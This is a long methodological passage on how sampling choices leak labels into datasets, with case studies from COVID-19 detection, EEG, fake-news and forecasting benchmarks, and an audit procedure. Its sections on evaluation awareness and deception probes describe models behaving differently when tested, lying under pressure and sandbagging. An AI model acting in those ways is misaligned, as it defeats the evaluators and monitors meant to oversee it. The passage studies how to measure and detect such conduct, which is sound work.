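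In a second version of the test, Shi and colleagues drew the members without matching quality, dates or word frequencies. On maths pages from the web, the AUC of a loss-based attack rose by 0.29, while that of the zlib attack fell by 0.31. A bad sampler can therefore also hide a real signal. An attack classifies texts with low scores as members, so if the non-members happen to have lower scores, the difference between the sources reduces its AUC.

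*Excess Separability* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the reported scores come largely from how researchers built the two sets, and that the true signal is small. Results from the random splits mostly support this, except for repeated texts and perhaps curated maths problems. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that attacks do work when they combine evidence from many documents. This is plausible, because a weak signal adds up over a large collection. But a slight difference between the sources adds up in the same way, so these tests need even more closely matched sets.

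### Forecasting questions about the past

Dates cause a different problem in tests of forecasting, where a model estimates the probability of future events. Because waiting for the answers can take months or years, researchers often ask about events that have already happened and use a model whose training data ends before them. Some studies claim that language models match or beat human forecasters. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) urge caution about these claims in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, because information from after the forecast date can reach the model in many ways and a good test score may not carry over to real forecasting.

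In a forecasting test, a search tool can leak the answer by returning an article written after the event. The choice of questions can also reveal the answers, even if the model had no access to text written after the forecast date.

Suppose that on 1 January 2025 someone writes 2,000 questions that ask whether an event will happen by a deadline. The deadline is the end of 2025 for half of them and the end of 2029 for the rest. In each half, the answer will eventually be "yes" for 300 questions and "no" for 700. In early 2026, a designer collects all the questions that already have an answer. These include all 1,000 questions with the 2025 deadline, but only those with the 2029 deadline whose event has already happened, say 60, all answered "yes". The other 940 have no answer yet because there is still time for the event to happen.

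The designer's dataset then has 1,060 questions, and every question with a 2029 deadline has the answer "yes". Among the long questions, the selection rate is 20% for positives and zero for negatives. A model that uses only the deadline has an AUC of 0.58 on this dataset and 0.5 on the original 2,000 questions. Questions about whether something will last have the opposite problem. For example, "Will the prime minister stay in office until 2029?" can be resolved early only if the answer is "no". Keeping only the questions whose deadline has passed would remove both cues.

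Writing the questions from later news articles causes another leak. Suppose that 10,000 unscheduled events, such as the resignation of a particular minister, are possible in some month, and that 100 of them happen. Newspapers report all 100 and also discuss 25 events that people expected but did not happen. A program that writes one question from each article produces 125 questions, and the answer to 80% of them is "yes", although only 1% of the possible events happened. A forecaster could do well by answering "yes" to any question that seems too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

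Scheduled events such as elections are less of a problem, because newspapers report the result whoever wins. But the wording of a question can still reveal the answer. "Will the minister resign over the harbour contract?" reveals a scandal that perhaps nobody knew about on the forecast date. Hiding later articles from the model does not help if the question contains what they reported.

### Wrong captions that read oddly

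In image-caption tests, the problem is usually in how designers write the wrong captions. These tests check whether a model that handles both images and text understands how the parts of a sentence fit together, by asking it to choose between a picture's true caption and a similar but wrong one. A simple template might turn "a woman holding an umbrella" into "an umbrella holding a woman", which anyone could reject without seeing the picture.

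*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found significant biases in all the benchmarks it examined that test whether a model can tell an image's correct caption from an altered one. Models that could not see the image did better than the best vision-language models. The cue is partly real, because a caption in which an umbrella holds a woman is implausible outside the dataset too, so these altered captions are largely easy negatives. The templates also produce clumsy grammar, which is a cue created by the sampler.

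As a remedy, Hsieh and colleagues had a large language model write wrong captions that were fluent and sensible, then refined the dataset to reduce the remaining biases. They retested existing models, including methods meant to improve this kind of understanding, and found that earlier work had greatly overestimated the improvements.

The new sampler still takes the two classes from different sources, because people wrote the true captions and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Hsieh and colleagues can only reduce the biases they measure. A classifier trained on part of the data to recognise machine-written text might still do better than chance without seeing the images.

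Winoground, a smaller benchmark from 2022, avoids this by pairing two images with two captions that use the same words in a different order. Each caption is right for one of the images, so a model that can't see the images can't tell which caption goes with which image. SugarCrepe++, a successor from 2024, gives each image two true captions with different wording and one wrong caption. This tests whether wording misleads a model, but a text-only system could compare the three captions and look for the one that disagrees with the other two.

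### Recognising an evaluation

Some researchers worry that a model could behave well only when it recognises a test, so they have begun to measure how well models recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from public benchmarks and others from real use, and asked models whether each one came from an evaluation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline.

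Here the label depends on the source by definition, because a question counts as an evaluation if it comes from a benchmark. A model could do quite well just by noticing that a prompt is a neat multiple-choice question. Whether that is a shortcut depends on what the test is for. If the worry is that models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, it doesn't matter how they recognise it. Multiple-choice questions are more common in evaluations than in ordinary conversations, so a model could also use this cue outside the dataset.

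This defence covers only differences that also exist outside the dataset. WildChat, for example, is a public collection of real conversations whose publishers anonymise names and contact details before release, as Shi and colleagues mention. If a designer took the examples of real use from such a collection, traces of the anonymisation would predict "real use", but the messages a model gets from actual users have no such traces. The age of the conversations could have a similar effect if all the examples of real use came from an earlier year than the benchmarks.

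The effect of such traces also depends on whether the model was trained on the dataset. Needham and colleagues asked models for a judgement without training them on these labels, so the models had to rely on what they already associated with evaluations and were less likely to use an arbitrary trace of one source. A classifier trained on labelled transcripts could learn to recognise each source. The human baseline doesn't show whether the models used such traces, because people can notice the same differences in style.

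Even without such traces, the negatives may be easy to classify, as when a casual chat about recipes is paired with an exam question. A high score on such pairs is weak evidence that a model would recognise an evaluation designed to look like ordinary work. Comparing realistic evaluations with real tasks of the same kind could test this separately.

### Detecting deception

Deception detectors usually learn from labelled examples. Many are linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers inside a language model while it reads or writes a text. Training a probe requires honest and deceptive examples, and it isn't obvious how to get them.

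One solution is to use the same statements for both classes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which compares eight earlier probes, describes several that do this. Their designers took true scientific statements and paired each with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be untruthful or dishonest. The topic and wording of a statement then can't predict its label. But the instruction always differs between the classes, so a probe may learn to detect that the model was told to be dishonest.

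The eight probes are all linear and differ mainly in their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested them on answers in which the model plays a persona at odds with the facts, and reports failures on role-play. It also notes that the designers of some probes present them as deception detectors, although the probes are mostly trained to detect lies. Role-play is a useful test because the model says false things on instruction without deceiving anybody, whereas falsehood, instruction and deception go together in the training data. A probe that responds to falsehood or to the instruction will therefore wrongly flag role-play as deception.

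Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) designed one of these probes and ran a control in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged only 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception. At this threshold, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests, so it doesn't respond to everything a model writes. But ordinary chat is an easy comparison because it rarely involves secrets, pressure or a reason to lie. Honest answers from the same scenarios as the deceptive ones are a harder test.

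*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses ten datasets of honest and dishonest responses, including role-play, lies under pressure, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a task). It argues for detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception. Specialized detectors would make sense if a model's internal activity differs from one kind of deception to another. But probes would also transfer poorly between datasets if each had learned the peculiarities of its own, and in that case the remedy would be better training data rather than more probes.

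As with evaluations, some differences between sources are part of the phenomenon being studied. Models may lie mostly when they are under pressure or have something to hide, so removing every sign of pressure from the deceptive examples would make them unrealistic. A detector of such situations could still help choose which conversations to check, but it would not show whether the model had lied. To test whether a probe can distinguish lies from honest answers, one can run the same scenario many times, sort the answers into honest and deceptive ones, and compute the AUC within each scenario. A probe that detects only the scenario would score about 0.5 on this test, however well it did across the whole collection.

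## Studies that collected the data again, and surveys of published work

An audit can find a cue in a dataset, but it doesn't show how much of a trained model's score depends on that cue. Four studies measured this by changing how they sampled the data. Two recorded new data, one from voices and one from brain activity. The other two drew new samples from existing X-rays and insurance claims.

### Recordings of people with and without COVID-19

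During the pandemic, many researchers trained models to recognise COVID-19 from a cough or a voice. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) counted 93 papers on the idea, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90. Their own study used recordings of 67,842 volunteers in England who had taken a PCR test, 23,514 of whom tested positive. Each volunteer read out a sentence, breathed out sharply three times and coughed.

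The volunteers came from two sources. Test and Trace, the national testing service, mostly tested people who had reported symptoms. REACT, a survey of infection rates, tested a random sample of the population, so a larger share of its volunteers were uninfected and presumably had no symptoms. Combining the two strengthened the link between symptoms and infection, so a model could do well by detecting whether someone sounded ill.

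In the dataset, the correlation between having symptoms and having COVID-19 was 0.66. In a general population with 2% infected, it would be 0.15. Part of this difference arises because the correlation also depends on the share of people infected. If 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms, the correlation is 0.15 when 2% are infected and about 0.45 when 35% are infected, as in the dataset. The rest of the increase, from 0.45 to 0.66, would come from who joined the study.

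The best model, which used the spoken sentence, had an AUC of 0.846 on a random split of the volunteers. Coppock and colleagues then built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched for age, gender, symptoms and recruitment source. The AUC fell to 0.619. Training on matched data as well raised it only to 0.635.

This drop overstates the effect of recruitment. COVID-19 does cause coughs, so matching on symptoms removes a true cue along with whatever recruitment added to it. Another test set from the same study helps to separate the two effects. It imitated the general population, with symptoms in 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected, and the AUC was 0.733. So roughly half of the drop comes from recruitment (0.846 to 0.733) and half from removing the true cue (0.733 to 0.619). This split is approximate because the model that scored 0.846 had a different training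 set.

The true cue is not very useful, since people can say whether they have symptoms. In the imitation of the general population, a rule based only on whether someone has any symptoms would have an AUC of 0.725, almost the same as the audio model's. A model that used a questionnaire about symptoms, age and similar facts got 0.757, and adding the audio raised this to 0.787. The recordings therefore contain a little information that the questionnaire doesn't. Some of it may come from differences that nobody measured, such as background noise, but tests of this were inconclusive. On another team's dataset, a questionnaire model also did better than the audio model (0.81 against 0.68).

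### X-rays from separate collections

For X-rays, the two classes often came from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind. The negatives were 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital, taken from a public collection. The positives came from an online collection of 408 images, mostly cut out of figures in scientific papers. A model could predict the label from any difference between the collections, such as arrows drawn on the images or the style of the letters marking left and right.

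According to DeGrave and colleagues, 312 of the 408 online images show COVID-19. By these counts, a rule that called every image from the online collection positive would have an AUC above 0.999.

They also made a second dataset from sources that seemed more alike. Its 96,270 negatives came from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, and its 1,596 positives came from several hospitals in the same region. The positives and negatives were from different periods. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

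| Training data | AUC on new images from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and online images | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish hospitals | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Networks trained on the Spanish data lost even more performance, although DeGrave and colleagues had expected that data to offer fewer shortcuts. Simpler models also lost performance.

To find out what the networks used, they edited individual images. In one example, they swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive patient, it fell only from almost 100% to about 99%, so the network also used something else. Swapping random patches of the same size generally had much less effect. This is only one pair of images, but maps of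 which pixels influenced the predictions often highlighted the markers in other images too.

Testing on images from a new hospital changes the patients as well as the markers. The online images probably show unusually clear cases, because doctors had chosen them for publication. Spanish patients, however, counted as positive after a laboratory test even if their lungs looked normal. To check whether this difference explained the drop in performance, DeGrave and colleagues trained new networks, counting Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had also seen signs of the disease. The gap remained, with an AUC of 0.973 on Spanish images and 0.74 on the other dataset.

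The score on the other dataset can also overstate medical knowledge if a shortcut works in both datasets. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex in both, which would help wherever more men than women had the disease.

A score on new data can also be too low, if a cue is associated with the opposite label there. The beam in a chest X-ray can enter from the front or the back of the body. Among the Spanish images, it enters from the front in 58.1% of the positives and 4.7% of the negatives, so this feature alone has an AUC of about 0.77. In the other dataset, it enters from the front in 26% of the online images and 40% of the hospital's. Relying on the Spanish pattern would lower a network's score there, even if the network had also learned something about the disease.

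*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later tested directly for particular cues. It reports that sharpness and contrast separated the classes in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of those three was a Spanish collection from the same project as the positive images that DeGrave and colleagues used. A dataset that passes a test for sharpness and contrast may therefore still contain other cues, or gain cues when someone adds negative images from elsewhere.

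### Records from a fixed time before the event

A sampler also determines when to observe each case. In studies that predict disease, researchers often take patients' records from a fixed time before the diagnosis, such as six months, and compare them with the records of healthy people. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, point out that this uses information from the future, because nobody knows when a doctor sees a patient whether a diagnosis is six months away.

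They demonstrated the problem with childbirth, which they chose as an extreme case. They used American insurance claims for 2015 to select 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December, and 30,000 women of the same ages and areas who did not give birth that year. The usual design takes one month of claims from three months before the birth. By then, the women who gave birth were all about six months pregnant, so the model only has to detect a pregnancy.

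Yuan and colleagues compared this with a design that could be used in practice, which takes everyone's January claims and predicts who will give birth later in the year. They plotted the AUCs without printing the numbers, but the order is clear. Models trained and tested with the usual design did best. Performance fell sharply when the same models were tested on the January claims. Models trained on January claims came in between.

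The January test is harder in itself, because a woman who gives birth in November wasn't pregnant in January. If births were spread evenly over the eleven months and claims revealed a pregnancy only from about its second month, a perfect pregnancy detector would find only the women due by the end of August, or 7 out of 11, and have an AUC of about 0.82. The models trained on January claims were given the same test, so their scores show how much of the drop comes from its difficulty. The remaining difference between them and the models trained the usual way comes from the training data.

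Most of the extra errors were missed births. For women due in October, November or December, the models trained the usual way confidently predicted no birth, while the models trained on January claims gave appropriately uncertain predictions. A neural network did better than logistic regression on the usual test but worse on the January claims, so choosing a model by its usual test score would have selected the worse one.

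The selection formula applies here if we treat each month of a woman's records as a separate case. Among the months before a birth, the sampler keeps only those in which the pregnancy is well advanced. The labels and the link between pregnancy and birth are both correct, but in the sampled data every future mother is already pregnant, which is not true of future mothers in general.

Most diseases have a less obvious turning point, so the loss could be smaller. In another example, Yuan and colleagues simulated studies of olive oil and heart attacks, using records of 3,188 nurses who had had a heart attack and 94,893 who had not. In the simulated studies that looked at one year of diet before the heart attack, olive oil seemed protective. Of those that looked at two years, only 41% found a statistically significant effect. Two published studies that disagreed about olive oil had used one year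 and two years respectively. The simulation suggests that the choice of period contributed to the disagreement, although the published studies also took place in different countries.

### Brain signals recorded one class at a time

In the brain-signal study, the order of recording created the cue. Spampinato and colleagues had recorded EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp, while six people looked at pictures of 40 kinds of object. They reported that a network could identify the kind of object from half a second of EEG with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

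Each person saw 2,000 pictures in 40 blocks of 50, with one block for each kind of object. EEG drifts slowly over time, so a short segment can reveal roughly when it was recorded, and therefore which kind of object was being shown. The test and training pictures came from the same blocks, so a network could label a test signal by matching it to its block, without using anything about the picture.

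Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, recorded one new volunteer looking at the same pictures twice, once in the original 40 blocks and once in 40 blocks with the same timing that mixed the kinds of object at random. They also split the original data differently, training on five people and testing on the sixth. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five classifiers on unfiltered signals.

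| Classifier | Original data, shared blocks | Original data, new person | New recording, one kind per block | New recording, kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 42.9 | 3.4 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Linear classifier | 94.0 | 3.4 | 100.0 | 2.7 |
| Small feed-forward network | 49.0 | 3.4 | 21.9 | 1.5 |
| Recurrent network | 93.7 | 2.7 | 63.1 | 0.7 |
| Convolutional network | 97.4 | 3.1 | 85.9 | 2.1 |

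When each block showed only one kind of object, the nearest-neighbour method still scored 99.9% using a single millisecond of the signal, taken at a random moment while the picture was on the screen. A classifier that relied on the brain's response to the picture should have needed more of the signal.

In another test, Li and colleagues took the recording in which the kinds of picture were mixed and gave every picture in a block the same made-up label. The labels had nothing to do with the pictures, but some classifiers predicted them almost perfectly. The block alone is therefore enough for a high score, at least in this volunteer.

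Removing slow signals from the original data lowered the original network's accuracy from about 93% to about 30%, which is still twelve times the accuracy of guessing. Some of the remaining accuracy could come from a real response to the pictures, but faster signals might also differ from block to block and contribute to it.

Each comparison has a weakness. EEG varies a lot between people, so a classifier might fail on a new person even if it had learned a real response. The new recordings come from one volunteer. A rapid mix of objects could weaken the brain's response to each of them. This is the main objection in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), a reply that also repeated the false-label test and found that block labels inflated accuracy by less than 10%, compared with about 50% in the work of Li and colleagues.

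The dispute is therefore about the size of the effect. The reply's figure isn't zero, and its objection to rapid mixing doesn't explain how classifiers could predict meaningless labels. Researchers could settle the dispute by showing each kind of object in several separate blocks, in random order, and holding out whole blocks for testing. The pictures would alternate more slowly, and a classifier could no longer do well just by recognising a block.

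### Oversampling before the split

Oversampling to correct a class imbalance can also inflate a score by putting near-copies of the test cases in the training data. Oversampling adds cases to a rare class by copying existing ones or making new ones from them. SMOTE, a common method, creates a new case at a point between a real case and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class. Oversampling the training data is reasonable, but if the designer does it before splitting the data, copies of the same case end up in both the training and test sets.

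*Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (Vandewiele and colleagues, 2020) examines the prediction of premature birth from electrical recordings of the womb. Many studies of one public dataset reported near-perfect results, although the problem is far from solved in practice. The dataset has only 38 recordings from pregnancies that ended early and 262 from other pregnancies.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the recordings contain no information about early birth, so the features are random numbers. The designer copies the 38 positives until there are 262, about seven of each, then splits all the cases at random into ten parts, trains the model on nine and tests it on the tenth. The model gives each test case the label of the most similar training case.

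Almost every positive in the test set has an identical copy in the training set, so the model gets nearly all of them right. For a negative, the most similar training case is equally likely to be any of the 38 different positives or the roughly 236 negatives, so the model is right about 86% of the time. Its average accuracy over the two classes is 93%, even though the data contain nothing to learn. If the designer splits the data first and copies only the training positives, the model gets about 13% of the positives and 87% of the negatives right, for an average of 50%.

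SMOTE has a similar effect, although its new cases aren't exact copies. If a new case lies close to two real ones and one of those is in the test set, the training set may contain a point very near that test case with the same label.

Oversampling before splitting lets the model memorize individual cases, which is a different fault from a cue created by the sampler. In the example, no feature predicts the label, so the model has no rule to apply to a new patient. Splitting before oversampling removes this leak completely, but it would not fix the left-right markers on the X-rays. SMOTE can also create a cue. If a record includes the number of earlier births, a point halfway between 1 and 2 gives 1.5, a value that appears only among the artificial positives.

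Vandewiele and colleagues reproduced the suspected studies to test their explanation. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) says they reproduced eleven, and describes a way to check reported scores without repeating the experiments. The method works because only certain scores are possible on a small dataset. For example, a model that misses one of 38 positives finds about 97% of them, so the share found can't be 99% in one round of tests on the original cases.

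### How many papers are affected

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) compiles reviews that had found leakage in published research. Seventeen of these reviews, dated 2012 to 2021, found leakage in a total of 275 papers. The reviews cover subjects as different as nutrition, satellite imaging and software engineering.

Nine of the seventeen also give the number of papers examined:

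| Subject | Review | Papers examined | Papers with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Bouwmeester et al. | 71 | 27 |
| Software engineering | Tu et al. | 58 | 11 |
| Satellite imaging | Nalepa et al. | 17 | 17 |
| Tractography (mapping nerve fibres) | Poulin et al. | 4 | 2 |
| Clinical epidemiology | Christodoulou et al. | 71 | 48 |
| Neuropsychiatry | Poldrack et al. | 100 | 53 |
| Medicine (premature birth) | Vandewiele et al. | 24 | 21 |
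| Radiology | Roberts et al. | 62 | 62 |
| IT operations | Lyu et al. | 9 | 3 |

Together, these nine reviews found leakage in 244 of 416 papers, or 59%. This isn't an estimate for all research that uses machine learning, because Kapoor and Narayanan were looking for reviews that had found leakage and their list would leave out any that found none. Reviewers are also more likely to examine a subject if its results look suspicious. The other eight reviews don't give the number of papers examined, and four of them each cover a single paper.

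The selection of studies is clearer for premature birth. Vandewiele and colleagues set out to cover every study that used the public dataset, so 21 of 24 is close to a complete count. But it covers only one small, unbalanced dataset, and near-perfect results on it had already attracted attention.

The totals also don't show how often the choice of cases caused the leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan have a separate category for sampling bias in the test set, but their table marks only which kinds of leakage each review found, not how many papers had each kind. For instance, the total includes the premature-birth studies, where the main suspected cause was oversampling rather than the choice of cases.

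Arp and colleagues did a similar survey of computer security, where researchers use models to detect things like malicious programs. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes ten common mistakes and estimates how many of the papers it analyzed made each one. It found that the mistakes were widespread, even in papers from the top conferences, so they are probably not limited to careless or obscure work. The rates could still differ in other fields or in less prominent papers.

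*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists both sampling bias and spurious correlations among the ten mistakes. A cue created by the sampling could count as either. For example, if the malicious programs come from one archive and the harmless ones from an app store, the sample is biased, and a detector that recognises the archive relies on a spurious correlation. But a sample can also be biased without revealing the label, so a count of papers with sampling bias would include some that have no such leak.

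## How to detect label leakage from sampling

Anyone checking a dataset for sampling bias also has to test whether the bias reveals the label. It makes sense to start with the tests that need only the dataset and a few minutes of computing, because the others need natural cases, a second sampler or the trained model.

### Step 1: List the sampling decisions

The first step is to list every decision that shaped the dataset: where and when each class was collected, which filters removed cases, how the negatives were made, and how the files were processed. Each decision is then checked for features it could change in one class but not the other.

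*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited "Fake and Real News", a dataset that researchers often use to train fake-news detectors. Its 21,417 real articles come from one news agency, Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Because the sources differ, the classes could differ in house style, subject matter, length, dates and image credits, whether or not the articles are true.

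If every case came from the same pool and the designer drew at random within each class, then by the selection formula the sampling created no cue and no feature is suspect, although the negatives may still be too easy. A short list of suspect features is not reassuring if nobody recorded how the cases were selected. Contestants in the KDD Cup, for example, didn't know that the organisers had combined data from different periods.

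### Step 2: Train a blind baseline

The next step is to train a model on the suspect features alone, such as identifiers, counts, lengths, dates and sources, and compare its accuracy with the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The comparison needs a confidence interval. If the model is right about a share p of n test cases, the 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With two equally common classes, the majority rate is 50%. An accuracy of 54% on 1,000 test cases has an interval from 50.9% to 57.1%, so the features probably carry some information about the label. With 200 test cases, the interval runs from 47.1% to 60.9%, and the same accuracy could be due to chance.

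Duplicates should be removed first, because a baseline can also score well by memorising them. In the fake-news data, 19.4% of the test articles in an ordinary random split also appeared word for word in the training data. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure is a useful check on the code. When Verma did this, the AUC was 0.497, about the same as guessing.

Verma's simplest baseline used only each article's "subject" field and had an F1 score of 1.000. The field has two values for real articles and six others for fake ones. Articles marked "politicsNews" are always real and those marked "politics" are always fake, so the field seems to reveal which source named the topic more than what the topic is.

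A strong blind baseline proves that a leak is available, but not that a given model uses it. For example, a detector given only the text of an article can't use a leak in the subject field. A leak can also exist when the baseline is weak, because the baseline tests only the features that someone thought to include. A baseline given only the length and date of each article would have missed the name "Reuters" in the text.

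Verma also trained a simple word-based classifier on small samples. The results show how easy the signal is to learn, although this is not a blind baseline because the classifier reads the articles. With 543 labelled articles, the classifier had an F1 of 0.933, about 95% of its score with all the training data. With 135 articles, it had an F1 of 0.680, not much better than labelling every article "fake" (about 0.631).

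Verma argues that tasks requiring real inference usually need more examples. The result suggests that something simple separates the classes, but it doesn't show whether the model should use it. Telling French from English also takes few examples, and the simple differences between them are legitimate to use. Slow learning doesn't rule out a leak either, since small transformers struggle to learn the odd-or-even rule.

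### Step 3: Compare the classes feature by feature

A table of each feature by class often shows where a baseline gets its score. These are some of the differences Verma found:

| Feature | Real articles | Fake articles |
|---|---|---|
| Contain "(Reuters)" | 99.21% | 0.04% |
| Duplicate texts | 225 | 6,026 |
| Texts under 50 characters | 1 | 835 |
| Dated outside the real articles' range | 0 | 2,926 |
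| Mean number of words after cleaning | 395.8 | 436.7 |

From the first row, we can calculate that the rule "real if it contains '(Reuters)', otherwise fake" classifies about 99.6% of the articles correctly. Part of this cue holds outside the dataset, where Reuters articles are also mostly accurate. But the absence of "(Reuters)" predicts "fake" only because the sampler took no real articles from any other outlet.

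A very reliable cue can matter little if it appears in few examples. All but one of the 836 very short texts are fake, but they make up only 3.6% of the fake articles. The difference in mean length is also hard to judge without knowing how much lengths vary within each class. Computing a separate AUC for each feature puts all the features on one scale.

If a feature clearly differs, the designer knows which sampling decision to recheck. Even if no single feature differs, a combination of features may predict the label, as the odd-or-even rule did, so this step can't replace the baseline.

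### What remained after cleaning

Verma removed the agency's name and the duplicates, then retrained the word-based classifier using only titles and article texts. Its F1 fell from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Removing the name alone lowered F1 by only 0.0049, even though the name almost perfectly separates the classes.

Many other cues also reveal the label. The classifier's strongest signs of a real article included "said" and the names of weekdays, while its signs of a fake one included "video", "featured image" and "getty images". After Verma deleted the 1,000 most heavily weighted words, a retrained classifier still had an F1 of 0.926. The classes differ in their whole editorial style, and deleting a list of words will not remove that difference.

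If the score barely changes when we remove a cue and retrain, a model can score about as well without the cue, but the first model may still have relied on it heavily. A large drop shows that the remaining features can't replace the cue.

### Step 4: Compare the negatives with natural cases

Suppose we mix equal numbers of the dataset's negatives and randomly chosen natural negatives, and train a classifier to tell them apart. By Bayes' rule, for cases with some feature t:

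odds of coming from the dataset = P(t | dataset negative) / P(t | natural negative) = P(kept | t, negative) / P(kept | negative)

The classifier therefore estimates how strongly the sampler favours negatives with each feature. The earlier sampler was nine times as likely to draw a negative without a feature as one with it, and half of the natural negatives had the feature, so 10% of the negatives in the dataset have it. The odds are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 with the feature and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 without it, and their ratio recovers the nine-to-one preference.

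If the designer kept all the positives, these odds show all the label information the sampler added. Otherwise, the positives need the same comparison, because sampling leaks labels only when it treats the two classes differently.

Natural cases often have no labels, so the comparison has to use random members of the population, including some positives. This hardly matters if positives are rare, but if they are common, the classifier can separate the designer's negatives from the population sample by label, even when the selection is unbiased. Suppose half the population is positive, and 95% of positives and 10% of negatives share a border. If the designer draws the negatives at random, 90% of them lack a shared border, compared with 47.5% of the population. A rule based on the border alone would tell the two groups apart 71% of the time. If only 1% of the population were positive, the same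 rule would be right 50.4% of the time.

A score near chance on new cases means this classifier found no sign of selection. For example, Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, drew three sets of images at random from one collection and trained a network to tell them apart. With up to 10,000 images per set, the network could reach 100% on the training images by memorising them, but it scored about 33% on new images, the same as guessing. One can run this control on any dataset by splitting the natural sample in two.

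### How faint a source trace can be

Experiments show that a network needs little information to recognise which dataset an image came from. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. When they used only pictures of cars, cropped from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Some datasets had more side views, for example, and others had more racing cars. *Name that manufacturer* (2020) describes a classifier that identified which of four brain-scan datasets an image came from with 66% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

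Liu and He repeated the test with three much larger and more varied collections of images from the internet. Their network got 84.7% right, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to look through the labelled training images. A network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%, so a very small model can learn traces that people find hard to see.

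A high score doesn't identify the trace. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and changed the colours. Accuracy stayed above 75%, and they concluded that low-level traces were not the main explanation. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point out that the collections differ in original image size, and that resizing images to a standard size leaves a trace. They gave trained networks artificial textures with no objects in them. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the small textures to the collection where small images are most common.

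They also trained networks on only the difference between each image and a copy that they had resized to the standard size and then back again. These networks scored 88% to 89%, slightly better than networks trained on the original images. But the difference images probably still show the outlines of objects, so the artificial textures are better evidence that size matters.

Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the content of the three collections differs much less than the earlier scores suggest. When they grouped the images by content, using features from a network trained without labels, the groups matched the collections for only 47% of the images. But grouping mostly finds the largest differences, such as animals versus buildings, and could miss a smaller, consistent one. A linear classifier trained on the same features identified the correct collection 67% of the time. *Understanding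 Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) also reports differences in content and object shape, using methods such as replacing each image with a map of its objects, which discards most of the texture.

Either kind of trace is a problem, and resizing every image to the same dimensions would not be enough to remove it.

### Step 5: Test on a second sampler

A second test set shows whether a trained model's performance depends on the sampler. The result is easiest to interpret when only the negatives change. Torralba and Efros trained detectors for cars and people on each of six image datasets, then kept the test positives and replaced the negatives with the same number drawn from all six datasets. On three of the datasets, performance fell by about 20%. Changing the whole dataset had a larger effect, but some of that effect may come from the different positives. A car classifier trained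 on Caltech-101, one of the six, had an average precision of 96.9% on Caltech-101 test images and a mean of 26.7% on the other datasets.

Verma tested the two fake-news detectors, a linear model that uses words and word pairs and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, in several ways. The table gives their AUCs.

| Test data | Linear model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
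| Later articles | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| Articles with different subject labels | 0.9872 | 0.9654 |
| LIAR (short political statements) | 0.5617 | 0.5691 |

The first three tests all use real articles from Reuters and fake ones from flagged outlets, so a model can still use house style to predict the label. A good score on a second test set is reassuring only if that set removes or reverses the suspected cue. Splitting the articles by date is therefore a poor test for this dataset, although it resembles how people would use a detector.

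Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. With different subject labels, the linear model's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81, but the share of fake articles also fell from 46% to 12%. When Verma restored the original share, the F1 was 0.94. Verma takes the fall in average precision, from 0.9995 to 0.9475, as the true loss, but average precision also falls when positives become rarer. AUC doesn't depend on the share of positives, and it fell by only about 0.012.

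DistilBERT failed more seriously on those articles, labelling about 77% of the real ones fake, even though its F1 had been 0.9995 on a validation set from the original sampler, which covered the same subjects as the training set. It still ranked most fake articles above most real ones, but its classification threshold no longer separated them well.

On LIAR, where fact-checkers rated each statement, both models were close to guessing. It is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the sampler, because the texts also differ in length, averaging 18 words in LIAR and about 415 in the articles. As with the SimpleLogic puzzles, training the same models on LIAR would show how much they can learn from it.

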